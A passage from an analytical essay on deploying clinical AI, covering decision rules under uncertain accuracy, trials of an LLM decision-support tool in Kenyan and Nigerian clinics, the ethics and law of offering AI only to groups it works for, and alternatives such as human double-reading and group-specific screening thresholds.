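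Maximin would give the same answer even if the tool might be perfect, because it depends only on the worst case. It tends to favour the option with a known result, which isn't always the one that looks cautious. Dominitz and Manski consider a clinician choosing between surveillance and an aggressive treatment that has the same outcome whether or not the patient is ill. Under maximin, the clinician would choose the aggressive treatment whenever the patient's risk of illness might be high enough to make it the better choice.

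Dominitz and Manski show that, under minimax regret, a clinician who knows only the lowest and highest possible risk should treat when the midpoint is above the threshold. The same reasoning favours the screening tool, since the midpoint of 35% and 90% is 62.5%, just above the break-even sensitivity of 59.5%. But the result depends heavily on the ends of the range. If the manager had thought sensitivity could be as low as 25%, the midpoint would have been 57.5% and the rule would have favoured the nurse.

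Dominitz and Manski propose a way to make those ends less rigid. The decision maker gives each possible value a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the regret at that value by its weight. Unlike probabilities, the weights don't have to add up to 1. If the manager gave half weight to every sensitivity above the break-even point, the nurse's largest regret would fall to 7.6 and the nurse would be the better choice. Choosing the weights still takes judgement, and we don't yet know whether doctors would find them useful.

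When a tool's performance in a group hasn't been measured, minimax regret has a clear advantage over maximin because it counts what patients lose if a good tool is withheld. Maximin would rule out any new tool that might be worse than existing care, however unlikely that is.

### The value of measuring first

These rules would all agree if the clinic knew the tool's sensitivity. Take the manager who thinks 35% is twice as likely as 90% and so keeps the nurse, for a net benefit of 20.25. If the manager could find out first, the clinic would switch to the tool only if its sensitivity was 90%, and the expected net benefit would rise to 25.3. The information is worth about five detected cases for every 1,000 people screened afterwards. A silent evaluation would cost the patients nothing in the meantime, because they would have seen the nurse anyway.

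A manager who thinks the two figures equally likely would lose the equivalent of about four detected cases by first testing the tool silently on 2,780 people, enough to find 139 cases at this prevalence. The better decision that followed would make up for this loss within another 700 people.

There is much less reason to wait if patients would otherwise get no screening. The tool beats no screening at every sensitivity from 35% to 90%, so measuring its sensitivity first couldn't change the decision, and waiting would lose the equivalent of about 60 detected cases. The clinic would do better to start using the tool and check a sample of its results along the way. But if false reassurance is a serious risk, measuring first becomes valuable again, because with r at 0.5 the tool needs a sensitivity of 46% to beat no screening and might not reach it.

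Gallifant and colleagues point out that a model in use can change what clinicians do and what happens to patients, so the measures that worked before its release may no longer work for checking it during use.

An imprecise measurement can still be useful. Suppose the 139 cases give an estimated sensitivity of 65%, plus or minus eight percentage points. If the true figure is within that range, the most the clinic could lose by choosing the tool falls from 12.25 to 1.25. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) expresses regret as the chance that the data lead to the wrong decision multiplied by the loss when they do. Near the break-even point, a wrong decision is quite likely but the loss is small, so a clinic should worry most about large errors.

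The clinic could also give the tool to some patients and the nurse to others. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that when either of two options might be better, some split between them always has a lower maximum regret than choosing one for everybody. Here, the best split sends 55% of patients to the tool and reduces the maximum regret from 12.25 to 6.8. If the clinic assigns patients at random and follows them all up, it is also running a randomized trial of the two options.

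### The Penda Health trials

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship, instead of a doctor. Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. The tool shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the officer has to acknowledge a red one but can ignore the advice. The care otherwise available is therefore a visit with an officer who doesn't have the tool.

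*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda had randomly given the AI tool to half of the clinical officers in each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors then reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had it.

The reviewers found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers with the tool, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. Those figures imply that they still found treatment errors in about half of the visits where officers had the tool. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. The larger gains came after Penda started coaching officers and showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved.

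Patients did about equally well in both groups. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered. Patients' own reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of their care, because those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

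*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in the same network, mainly of patient outcomes. The trial randomised 103 officers at 16 clinics and analysed results for 9,347 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

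Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was probably higher with the tool, and the adjusted odds lower, because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the true effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, so a large benefit is unlikely.

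Officers with the tool again wrote better notes, and reviewers were more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. But the trial found no clear difference in whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics, or in how officers diagnosed and treated high blood pressure.

Some benefits may take longer than 14 days to appear. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes an officer who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until an alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Such cases are rare, and Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

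Penda's existing care was also a high standard for comparison. Its earlier software, which gave fixed reminders for common conditions, had helped raise adherence to guidelines from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. The same AI tool might do more good in a clinic with lower standards, but it might also do more harm if the staff were less able to spot bad advice.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), by many of the same researchers, reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when Penda was using an earlier version of the tool. The tool gave actively harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of those the advice ended up in the officer's final notes. It fully removed a risk from the officer's original notes in 118 visits, so it seems to have done more good than harm. Penda's own audit of about 100 responses from that version had found none that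 were harmful. If the true rate was 7.8%, chance alone would almost never produce that result, so the two sets of reviewers probably had different standards.

### Evidence from doctors who saw the same patients

Reviewers who read only the notes can mistake better documentation for better care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested for this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, and revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor at the clinic examined each patient separately and provided the treatment. The doctor later rated both plans without being told which was which.

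After using the tool, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they said it improved care in 95% of visits. But the doctors found an error in 64% of the original plans and almost as many of the revised ones. Missing medicines became slightly less common, falling by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, but the number of unhelpful tests rose. Laboratory results showed that, with the model's help, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and didn't detect significantly more disease.

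Academic doctors who reviewed 59 of the patients using only the written records found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. The clinic's doctors found a fall of only four points for the same patients, which could have been chance. The academics may have been better at judging long-term risks, especially from high blood pressure. But the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about the lower error rates in the first Penda study, which also came from reviewers who read only the notes.

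### Is a weak system better than nothing?

A system that is better than no care may still be worse than a nurse, or add nothing to what the nurse does. In the example above, the degraded tool beats no screening by 20.5 to 0, which supports the common argument that a weak system is better than nothing where clinicians are scarce. But patients in Nairobi and Kano already had clinical officers or health workers, and adding AI advice to their care produced little or no measurable improvement in patient outcomes or in the treatment plans as judged by doctors on site.

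The argument also assumes that patients get treated once the system finds their disease. If only some of the 30 patients the tool correctly flags receive treatment, its benefit shrinks, while the false alarms still do harm. At the same w, the tool is worse than nothing if fewer than 32% of those 30 patients are treated. In the second Penda trial, only 59 of the 285 adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure (21%) started treatment. Some of the others may have needed another reading first, and false alarms do less harm when few people go on to further tests. Even so, before buying a screening tool, a health ministry should check that it can treat the patients the tool finds.

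Another worry is that cheap software will take money or attention away from hiring and training staff. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026) reports that, in Rwanda, reviewers rated language models' answers above those of local clinicians, and that the models' answers cost less than a five-hundredth as much each. A ministry could easily take that as a reason to hire fewer clinicians, but clinicians also examine and treat patients. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in Nigeria in which adding one doctor to a public clinic improved the quality of care and patients' health.

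AI may displace spending on staff, but there is no direct evidence that it does, because none of the trials in Kenya and Nigeria measured this. The model cost Penda about four cents per patient, which leaves most of a clinic's budget untouched, although that figure excludes the surrounding software and the coaching that clinical officers needed. The fair comparison is with the best other use of the same money, which may not be a new doctor when the tool is so cheap.

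Agweyu and colleagues warn that relying on the tool for a long time could weaken staff skills. In the first Penda study, skills seemed to improve, since the share of visits where the tool's first check raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers who used it. But that study lasted less than three months.

The comparator can also become out of date. The Borgen Project reports that the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan in January 2026 to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary-care clinics, starting in Rwanda. The results of the second Penda trial came out several months later. Once a system is in that many clinics, it may stay there because staff are used to it, even if better care becomes affordable. If the clinic in the example later hired a specialist whom every patient could see, keeping the degraded tool would lose the equivalent of 17 detected cases per 1,000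 people screened. A funder or regulator could reduce this risk by recording which comparator justified the tool and setting a date to repeat the comparison.

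## Is it fair to offer a system only to the groups it works for?

Suppose a clinic compares a system with its existing care and finds that the system would help most patients but do one group more harm than good. Giving the system to everyone would hurt that group, and giving it to nobody would deny the other patients a benefit. Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that selective deployment is sometimes the fairest choice, even when the excluded group has suffered past injustice. They base the argument on two cases, a breast cancer model and a skin app.

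### A breast cancer model for women only

Researchers at the University of Cambridge used the health data of almost a million women to train a model that predicts how a woman with breast cancer would do under different treatments. Both doctors and patients use it. The researchers left men out because only about one in 100 patients is male, and because hormonal and other differences make it risky to assume that men will respond as women do. Men with breast cancer are 35% more likely to die of it than women with the disease, so they need good predictions at least as much.

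Vandersluis and Savulescu defend the researchers' decision with four premises:

1. Women with breast cancer have an urgent claim to help. The United States has about 300,000 new cases of the disease and almost 45,000 deaths a year.
2. Men lose nothing when women get the model, because their own care stays the same.
3. Releasing the model for men could have harmed them, and training it on the sparse male data could have made it less accurate for women.
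4. Making women wait until the model works for men would give up a very large benefit for the sake of equality.

If all four are true, delay hurts women, universal deployment hurts men, and selective deployment hurts nobody.

The claim that the model would harm men is a prediction. Goetz and colleagues, one of whom helped to build the model, say that it is "expected to underperform" in men because the training data left them out, but its performance in men has not been measured. Doctors also have little evidence on treating men, because clinical trials rarely include them, so the model's advice might be no worse than the doctors' own. Researchers could test this by running the model on the records of men whose outcomes are known. The United States has about 3,000 new male cases a year, so a few years of records might be enough for a rough answer.

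### DermAssist and historic injustice

In 2020 Google published results from a program that identified skin conditions, including the skin cancer melanoma, about as well as dermatologists and better than general practitioners or nurses. A year later Google used the program in DermAssist, a phone app released in Europe to people of every skin tone. Google self-certified the app, as EU law then allowed for devices in the lowest risk class.

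Only 46 of the 16,530 training samples and one of the 4,146 validation samples came from people with the darkest skin type. The program covered 26 conditions, so it had, on average, fewer than two training samples per condition from this group. Google said it gathered more data before the launch, but Vandersluis and Savulescu found no public information on how the app performed in use. They therefore ask whether Google should have offered the app only to people with light skin if, hypothetically, it helped them with melanoma but harmed dark-skinned people, for example by missing their cancers.

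The numbers for melanoma resemble those in the breast cancer case. Light-skinned melanoma patients outnumber dark-skinned ones by about 30 to 1, which implies that roughly 3,200 of the 100,000 new US cases each year are in dark-skinned patients. Melanoma also looks somewhat different on dark skin, and doctors tend to diagnose it later.

Past injustice may help explain why data on dark skin is so scarce. Dark-skinned patients have had less access to health care and good reasons to distrust medical research. In the Tuskegee study, US researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated to see how the disease developed. If wrongs like these helped create the gap in the data, excluding dark-skinned patients because of that gap harms them again. They may also need the app more, because their existing care is worse.

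Google also has a weaker excuse than a university team for lacking representative data, since a company then worth $1.5 trillion could presumably have paid for it. Vandersluis and Savulescu set this aside by assuming that money alone couldn't have closed the gap quickly, which is a large assumption. If it is false, Google should have collected the data before releasing the app.

Vandersluis and Savulescu compare the app with emergency care. A hospital that turned dark-skinned patients away from its emergency room would be blatantly racist, because it could treat them if it chose to. But if the knowledge needed to build an accurate app for dark-skinned patients doesn't exist, nobody can give them one just by choosing to. They admit that the contrast is imperfect, since the knowledge may be missing only because nobody tried hard enough to get it.

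They conclude that past injustice gives dark-skinned patients a claim to extra help, but that withholding a useful app from light-skinned patients is a poor way to provide it. Their recommendation depends on how the app would affect the group for which there is little data.

| Effect on the group with little data | Who should get the system |
|---|---|
| More good than harm | Everyone, with accuracy figures for each group |
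| More harm than good, and clinics can identify the group | Only the groups it helps |
| More harm than good, and clinics can't identify the group | Nobody yet |

DermAssist might belong in the top row. Its settings appear to produce many false alarms in dark-skinned users, but the app could still help those users overall if the alarms led more of them to see a specialist and get treatment.

Selective deployment also comes with conditions. The developer has to tell the excluded patients why it has left them out and when it expects to include them. These patients should get easier and cheaper access to human clinicians, who need better training in diagnosing them. The developer must urgently collect the missing data, and regulators should check that the developer has a good scientific reason for the exclusion and is keeping to its plan. Meeting these conditions could be expensive. A skin app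 is appealing partly because dermatologists are scarce, and the excluded patients would need more of their time.

### Levelling down and the priority view

Delaying the Cambridge model until it worked for men would be levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off. Egalitarians, who think equality is valuable in itself, face the awkward conclusion that taking the model away from women would be good in one respect, although no man would gain from it. A moderate egalitarian can reply that the harm to women easily outweighs this good, but critics don't think it would be good in any respect.

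The philosopher Derek Parfit described an alternative, the priority view, on which a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off, but the gap between people doesn't matter in itself. Vandersluis and Savulescu adopt this view and stress that the priority is limited, so a large enough benefit to better-off people can outweigh a small one to people who are worse off.

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025), in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, give an example on which these theories disagree. Human graders detect 90% of serious diabetic retinopathy cases in every group. Two algorithms would each detect 100% of cases outside one ethnic group, M. Within M, the first would detect 97% and the second 89%.

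| Option | Cases detected in group M | Cases detected in others |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders for everyone | 90% | 90% |
| First algorithm for everyone | 97% | 100% |
| Second algorithm for everyone | 89% | 100% |
| Second algorithm for others, graders for group M | 90% | 100% |

The first algorithm creates a gap between the groups, so a strict egalitarian would have to forbid it, even though the ban would lose group M seven detected cases in every 100. The priority view supports using it on everyone. The second algorithm is slightly worse for group M than the graders. Using it only on other patients gives them its full benefit and leaves group M no worse off than before. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer argue that using the second algorithm on everyone is wrong under every reasonable theory of justice.

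In group M, the second algorithm is one percentage point worse than the graders, a difference that would be hard to detect in practice. Measuring a sensitivity near 90% to within one point takes about 3,500 patients with the disease, and a small group may never provide that many.

The priority view can also favour delay, but only if the delay helps the worse-off group. Suppose a region has 30 new light-skinned melanoma patients and one new dark-skinned patient each year. Under selective deployment, the company releases its app for light skin now and for dark skin in five years. If the regulator instead forbids any release until the app works for everyone, the company hurries and finishes in two years. The ban denies the app to 60 light-skinned patients and gives it to three dark-skinned patients who would otherwise have gone without. If the app helps each patient equally, the ban is better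 only if a benefit to a dark-skinned patient counts more than 20 times as much as the same benefit to a light-skinned patient.

That is a lot of priority, but the amount needed depends on how rare the disease is in the excluded group. If there were three light-skinned patients for every dark-skinned one, a benefit to a dark-skinned patient would need to count only twice as much. Vandersluis and Savulescu warn against extending their conclusions to common conditions such as diabetes, which affects darker-skinned people disproportionately and offers many more chances to collect data. If the ban didn't speed up the company's work at all, no amount of priority would justify it.

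### Does exclusion compound disadvantage?

Many people would still object to giving light-skinned patients a new benefit first when they already get better care. Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that the principle behind this objection, that no group may receive a benefit before another, would also have required women to wait for the Cambridge model. Limiting the principle to groups that have suffered historic injustice doesn't avoid this, because women would still have to wait for men of African descent, who get breast cancer more often than white men. Most people would reject both conclusions.

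This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that equality must always come first, but it is less effective against someone who doubts that the excluded patients' care will stay the same. *Selective Deployment of AI in Healthcare* (Feldblyum Le Blevennec, 2025) argues that human expertise could decline over the long term as algorithms take over. Small groups that the algorithm excludes, such as people with rare diseases, would still depend on that expertise. If dermatologists stopped examining most patients because an app did it, they would get less practice, and the hospital might employ fewer of them. The excluded patients would then be worse off than if nobody had released the app.

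Better training for clinicians would help, but only if hospitals kept paying for it after most of their patients had moved to the algorithm. There is no direct evidence yet that selective deployment has this effect. The risk is greatest for a system that replaces a clinician's judgement entirely, and smaller for one like the Cambridge model, which gives predictions to doctors who still treat patients of both sexes.

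*Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* argues that better results overall aren't enough if the people left worse off come disproportionately from groups that already suffer the most injustice. This clearly counts against universal deployment of an app that harms dark-skinned patients. It also counts against selective deployment if money and skill are diverted from the care that excluded patients still use.

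How a developer defines the excluded group also matters. Goetz and colleagues think biological differences can justify exclusion more easily than social categories can, because excluding people by social category may repeat past discrimination. Race would also be a poor criterion for a skin app because people of the same race can have very different skin tones. Skin tone is more relevant, since it can affect how the app analyses a photograph.

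### Is the benefit to the included group real?

All of this assumes that the system does a lot of good for the patients who get it. Gallifant and colleagues doubt that developers can know this when they decide whom to exclude, and they want proof of better patient outcomes before anyone calls a system effective. A model's results are usually best during development, so the benefit meant to justify the exclusion may be much smaller in practice.

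They also think that poor results in one group can indicate a problem with the whole model. A difference in results between men and women for breast cancer may reflect biology. But if a model's accuracy depends on race where race shouldn't matter, it may have learned patterns of unequal care instead of signs of disease. Such patterns are fragile, so the model could also fail for the majority when hospitals change how they treat patients, and excluding the minority would make this problem harder to notice without fixing it.

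Vandersluis and Savulescu partly accept the point about benefit. They write that a large benefit from DermAssist to light-skinned patients is "postulated, but not proven", and they defend the Cambridge model by saying that it predicts well, which isn't the same as helping women live longer. The Penda trials in Kenya are a good reason to take this difference seriously, since clinical officers with the AI tool made better decisions on paper, but their patients did about as well as the patients of officers without it.

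This objection supports testing whether the system improves outcomes in the majority before using their benefit to justify excluding others. It does not support universal deployment, which would expose even more people to an unproven system. If the system does little good, the excluded patients lose little by not having it, though they could still be worse off if the hospital paid for it by cutting care they rely on.

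### Why exclusion may not end

Vandersluis and Savulescu call selective deployment a short-term solution, but they accept that some groups are so small that an algorithm may never work for them. They think the main duty to those patients is to prevent the system from being used on them by accident and to provide good human care permanently.

Other groups are large enough to include but expensive to study. Vandersluis and Savulescu again apply the priority view to these groups. They argue that developers should collect the data even when it costs more per person than data on the majority, and that the more disadvantaged the group, the smaller the benefit needed to justify the expense. They add that excluded patients can gain from being included later, because the developer will have found some of the system's faults by then, and that success in the first groups should make it more urgent to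 include the rest.

A company that sells to the majority has little commercial reason to include everyone else. Vandersluis and Savulescu acknowledge that letting companies release a "majority" version, with only a vague promise of later ones, could lead them to pay even less attention to minorities, so they want regulators to enforce the plan. Without a deadline and a penalty for missing it, the promise costs the company almost nothing. IDx-DR was authorised for adults in 2018, and its label still excludes everyone under 22.

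### Myriad's breast cancer risk score

The US company Myriad Genetics ended an ancestry restriction on riskScore, a polygenic risk score that adds up the small effects of many common genetic variants to estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer. Myriad launched it on 5 September 2017 as a free addition to its hereditary cancer test, according to Medtech Insight's *New Data Validates Myriad's myRisk Hereditary Breast Cancer Test, Enhanced With riskScore*. Women could get a score if they tested negative for the rarer mutations that greatly raise the risk. Myriad had validated riskScore in women of European ancestry, and at first didn't offer it to women who reported any ancestry other than European or Ashkenazi Jewish.

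The company had a scientific reason for this. Upworthy Science's *Genetic Testing Companies Are Facing a Racial Bias Problem* quotes Holly Pederson, a Cleveland Clinic doctor who worked with Myriad on a new version. Pederson explained that the old score was twice as high in Black women as in white women, although Black women's rate of breast cancer was similar or lower. Using the score on them could have led to needless scans and anxiety, and might have influenced decisions about preventive surgery.

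On 2 August 2021, almost four years after the first launch, Myriad Genetics (2021) released a version for women of all ancestries. The company offered free updated results to women who had taken the test since 2017 but couldn't get a score because of their ancestry. The new version uses 56 genetic variants to estimate how much of a woman's ancestry is African, East Asian and European, and weights 93 cancer-related variants accordingly.

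Hughes, Tiemeny and colleagues tested this version on 62,707 patients in *Ancestrally unbiased polygenic breast cancer (BC) risk assessment*. They found that it was calibrated in every group, while an older score for European women was not calibrated for other ancestries. But it was less good at separating high-risk from low-risk women among Black patients. They measured this with an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of breast cancer rise with each standard deviation of the score. A value of 1 would mean the score carries no information. Simmons, Hughes and other Myriad researchers later compared this version with one that uses 383 variants.

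| Study and version | Black women | White or European women |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 study, 149 variants | 1.23 | 1.44 |
| 2024 study, 149 variants | 1.27 | 1.46 |
| 2024 study, 383 variants | 1.37 | 1.60 |

The 2024 figures come from *A second-generation polygenic risk score (PRS) based on genetic ancestry* (Simmons, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which tested both versions on 146,112 women, including 17,529 Black women. The newer version was better for both groups, but still worked less well for Black women than the old version did for European women. If the scores follow a bell curve, the newer version's odds ratios correspond to an AUC of about 0.59 for Black women and 0.63 for European women. Neither is high, which is one reason Myriad combines the score with family history and other risk factors.

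Myriad Genetics' *Launch of first polygenic breast cancer risk assessment score validated for women* (2021) reports that in most groups, women with scores in the top tenth had about twice the risk of a typical woman, but Black women in the top tenth had only 44% more. A high score is therefore less informative about a Black woman's risk.

In a later study, *Validation of a clinical breast cancer risk assessment tool*, Mabey, Hughes and colleagues (2024) linked the test results of 130,058 patients to their medical claims to see who developed cancer, and found that the combined risk estimate was well calibrated. But they followed half of the patients for about a year or less and recorded only 340 cancers. If Black women made up 12% of the patients, as in the study by Simmons and colleagues, and had 12% of the cancers, they would have had about 41 cancers, too few to check a risk score closely.

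Myriad's exclusion ended after four years, when every woman could get a score, but the difference in quality has lasted much longer. ecancer's *New genetic tools offer more accurate breast cancer prediction* (February 2026) described scores that University of Chicago researchers had developed for women of African ancestry because existing genetic models still failed to predict their risk accurately.

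Myriad also had an advantage that many developers lack. The women it excluded from the score could still take the hereditary cancer test, so laboratories kept collecting their DNA and cancer histories. Hughes and colleagues built the African part of the new score with data from 31,126 African American patients referred for that kind of testing. A company that stops a skin app from accepting photographs of dark skin gets no such data. A regulator deciding whether to believe that an exclusion is temporary may learn most by asking where the missing data will come from.

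The rival company Ambry Genetics, which had launched its own score in 2018, instead stopped offering it to anyone in April 2021, saying it wanted to reduce disparities and follow current guidelines. This looks like levelling down, since white customers lost the score without anyone else gaining one. But the loss may have been small. In September 2020 the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres, had advised against using polygenic scores in routine care because they were too hard to interpret. That advice also weakens the case for Myriad's selective launch, and Gallifant and colleagues raise the same kind of doubt about benefits to the included group.

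### Is exclusion by race or sex lawful?

Myriad asked women about their ancestry to decide whom to exclude, which brings selective deployment close to what anti-discrimination law forbids. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) defines discrimination as treating like cases differently without a significant enough moral difference between them, and counts a treatment's effectiveness as a relevant difference. Courts and regulators don't always accept that reasoning, particularly when the distinction is racial.

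In the United States, the main law is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections* explains that a 2024 rule applies it to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI. Hospitals and other organisations covered by the rule must also take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use these tools, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*.

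In October 2025 a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) confirmed the following June that the other provisions remain in force. A hospital that refused to use an AI on Black patients would therefore have to justify an explicit racial distinction, even if it was following the maker's label. The rule doesn't forbid every distinction on the list, since age limits on medical devices are routine. But racial distinctions generally get much closer scrutiny in US law than distinctions by age or sex, so an exclusion like the one in the Cambridge model would be easier to defend than a racial one.

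Offering the AI to everyone carries a different legal risk. If it makes more mistakes on dark skin, it may have a disparate impact, meaning that a neutral practice harms one group more than others. In 2026 HHS stopped using disparate impact to find discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). The Section 1557 rule still includes a duty to reduce discrimination from AI tools, but it is unclear how strictly HHS will now apply that duty to an AI that is simply less accurate for one race.

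HHS is still enforcing Title VI and Section 1557 in other areas. In September 2026 it announced that Duke University's medical school had violated both laws in its admissions. The case would make a cautious hospital more reluctant to adopt any policy that sorts people by race, even though it didn't concern patients or AI.

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 covers both public and private health services. It generally allows no justification for direct discrimination by race, which it defines to include colour. A clinic could argue that patients for whom an app doesn't work aren't comparable to those for whom it does, because their circumstances are materially different, but this argument might fail. The Act has specific exceptions that let a clinic offer single-sex services if doing so is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Offering a less accurate app to everyone would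 more likely raise a claim of indirect discrimination, which the clinic can defend on the same test of proportionality.

EU law draws a similar line. The 2000 directive on racial equality covers health care and has no general defence for direct discrimination. The 2004 directive on equal treatment of men and women in goods and services is more permissive. According to its preamble, differences in health care that result from physical differences between the sexes are not discrimination, because the situations aren't comparable. That fits the Cambridge model well, but the race directive has no equivalent statement about skin colour.

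Vandersluis and Savulescu suspected that the law in many countries might favour universal deployment even when exclusion would protect patients better. Current law on race seems to do this. A company that writes a racial limit into its label creates a legal problem for every hospital that follows it, which gives companies another reason to leave race off. Myriad's current score still treats women differently by ancestry, because it weights their genetic variants differently, but it gives every woman a result. That is probably much easier to defend in court than refusing to give some women one.

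## What can be done short of excluding a group?

Myriad ended its exclusion by building a new score. Hospitals and regulators can also avoid excluding a group by changing how they use an existing system. They can add a human check, change the alarm threshold, require more evidence after release, or run the system for a while before anyone acts on its results.

### Mitigated deployment

Abdulrahman and Trengove (2025), in *Mitigated deployment strategy for ethical AI in clinical settings*, propose an alternative to selective deployment in which a hospital uses the system for everyone but adds safeguards to its workflow for under-represented groups. Clinicians work alongside the system, and its performance in each group should improve as data from real use accumulate.

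Abdulrahman and Trengove's related article, *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* (2025), applies similar reasoning to breast screening in England's National Health Service. Two people read each mammogram. If an AI replaced one of them and wrongly flagged a healthy woman, the human reader could query the result and ask for a third opinion. If the human made the same mistake, specialists would still review the case before deciding on a biopsy. The article cites a study in which a commercial program raised more false alarms on Black patients' mammograms, the kind of error these checks can catch.

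The same checks are less effective at preventing missed cancers. If the program and the human reader both clear a mammogram, there is no disagreement for a third reader to settle.

The value of a second reader depends on whether the two readers make the same mistakes. The degraded tool from the earlier example has 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and the nurse has 50% and 90%. If the clinic refers anyone whom either of them flags, and their errors are independent, together they find 80% of cases and clear 72% of healthy people. With a false alarm again counting a twentieth as much as a detected case, the net benefit is 26.7 per 1,000 people, compared with about 20 for either alone. If the nurse accepts whatever the tool reports, the net benefit is only 20.5, the same as using the tool alone.

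A human check can protect a group in which the system's performance hasn't been measured, because it works even if no one knows how the system fails. But it needs capable clinicians, and the clinics with the most to gain from AI often have too few of them. A clinic using IDx-DR would have to find a doctor to check the images, as the ACCESS trial did. If the clinic can recheck only the patients at risk of a wrong result, it also has to identify them, which is just as hard as identifying them for exclusion.

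### Different thresholds for different groups

Bowel cancer screening has already tested another approach. The faecal immunochemical test (FIT) measures blood in a stool sample, and people above a threshold go on to further tests, usually a colonoscopy. FIT doesn't use AI, but like many AI systems, it works less well for one group. Women tend to have less blood in their samples than men, and at any given threshold the test detects a smaller share of their cancers.

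Sweden refers women at 40 micrograms of blood per gram of stool and men at 80. Abdulrahman and Trengove report that this made cancer detection more equal between the sexes but led to more colonoscopies that found nothing. They also cite Swedish evidence that the lower threshold found cancer in "nearly 25%" of women whom a single threshold for both sexes would have cleared. The figure more likely means that nearly a quarter of the cancers detected in women would otherwise have gone undetected, because the literal reading implies a cancer rate about four times that among everyone referred in England, where the threshold is much higher.

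England uses one threshold for both sexes and is now lowering it from 120 micrograms to 80. The UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026) reports modelling that predicts 36% more positive tests, 663 more detected cancers and 2,017 more high-risk polyps (growths that can turn into cancer) each year. In 2023–24 the programme called 83,112 people for further tests and found 5,320 cancers, according to the Royal College of General Practitioners. A 36% rise would mean calling about 30,000 more people a year, or 45 for each extra cancer found, compared with an average of 16 at the old threshold.

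Many of those 45 will have an unnecessary colonoscopy, but some will have a polyp removed before it becomes dangerous. The model predicts that after 25 years, 867 fewer people will die of bowel cancer each year. In a pilot at eight screening services, the lower threshold and closer work between teams led to the detection of over 60 additional cancers and nearly 500 high-risk polyps, according to NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026).

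The change will help women but won't close the gap. England's new threshold is the same as Sweden's for men and twice Sweden's for women. The committee recommended a more sensitive test in 2018, but the rollout should finish only in March 2028 because screening centres need time to recruit staff. Lincolnshire was in the first wave in April 2026 (United Lincolnshire Hospitals' *Changes to bowel cancer screening home-testing to start in April 2026* (2026)). Until the rollout ends, two people with the same result can get different care depending on where they live.

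When colonoscopies are scarce, finding the same share of cancers in women and men may not find the most cancers overall. Suppose 2% of women with results between 40 and 80 have cancer, compared with 3% of men with results between 80 and 120. A hospital with 1,000 spare colonoscopies would find 20 cancers by lowering the women's threshold and 30 by lowering the men's. The Ugandan tuberculosis study used thresholds at which everyone had the same risk, and those were higher for older women than for young men. Catching the same share of cases in each group can instead require lowering the threshold for older women and raising it for young men.

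A hospital could also equalise detection by raising the men's threshold, which would require no extra colonoscopies. Abdulrahman and Trengove reject this as levelling down, since it would miss more cancers in men. They think a group-specific threshold is most suitable when:

- subgroup analysis has shown that the test underdiagnoses the group,
- the follow-up procedure is low-risk and the potential gain is high, and
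- a person checks the patient before that procedure, as specialist nurses do before a colonoscopy.

On the second condition, they cite a trial in which about 12,000 people had a screening colonoscopy and none had a perforated bowel or died within 30 days. That is reassuring, although people with a positive stool test are more likely to need a polyp removed, which adds some risk. A brain biopsy would be much riskier than a colonoscopy.

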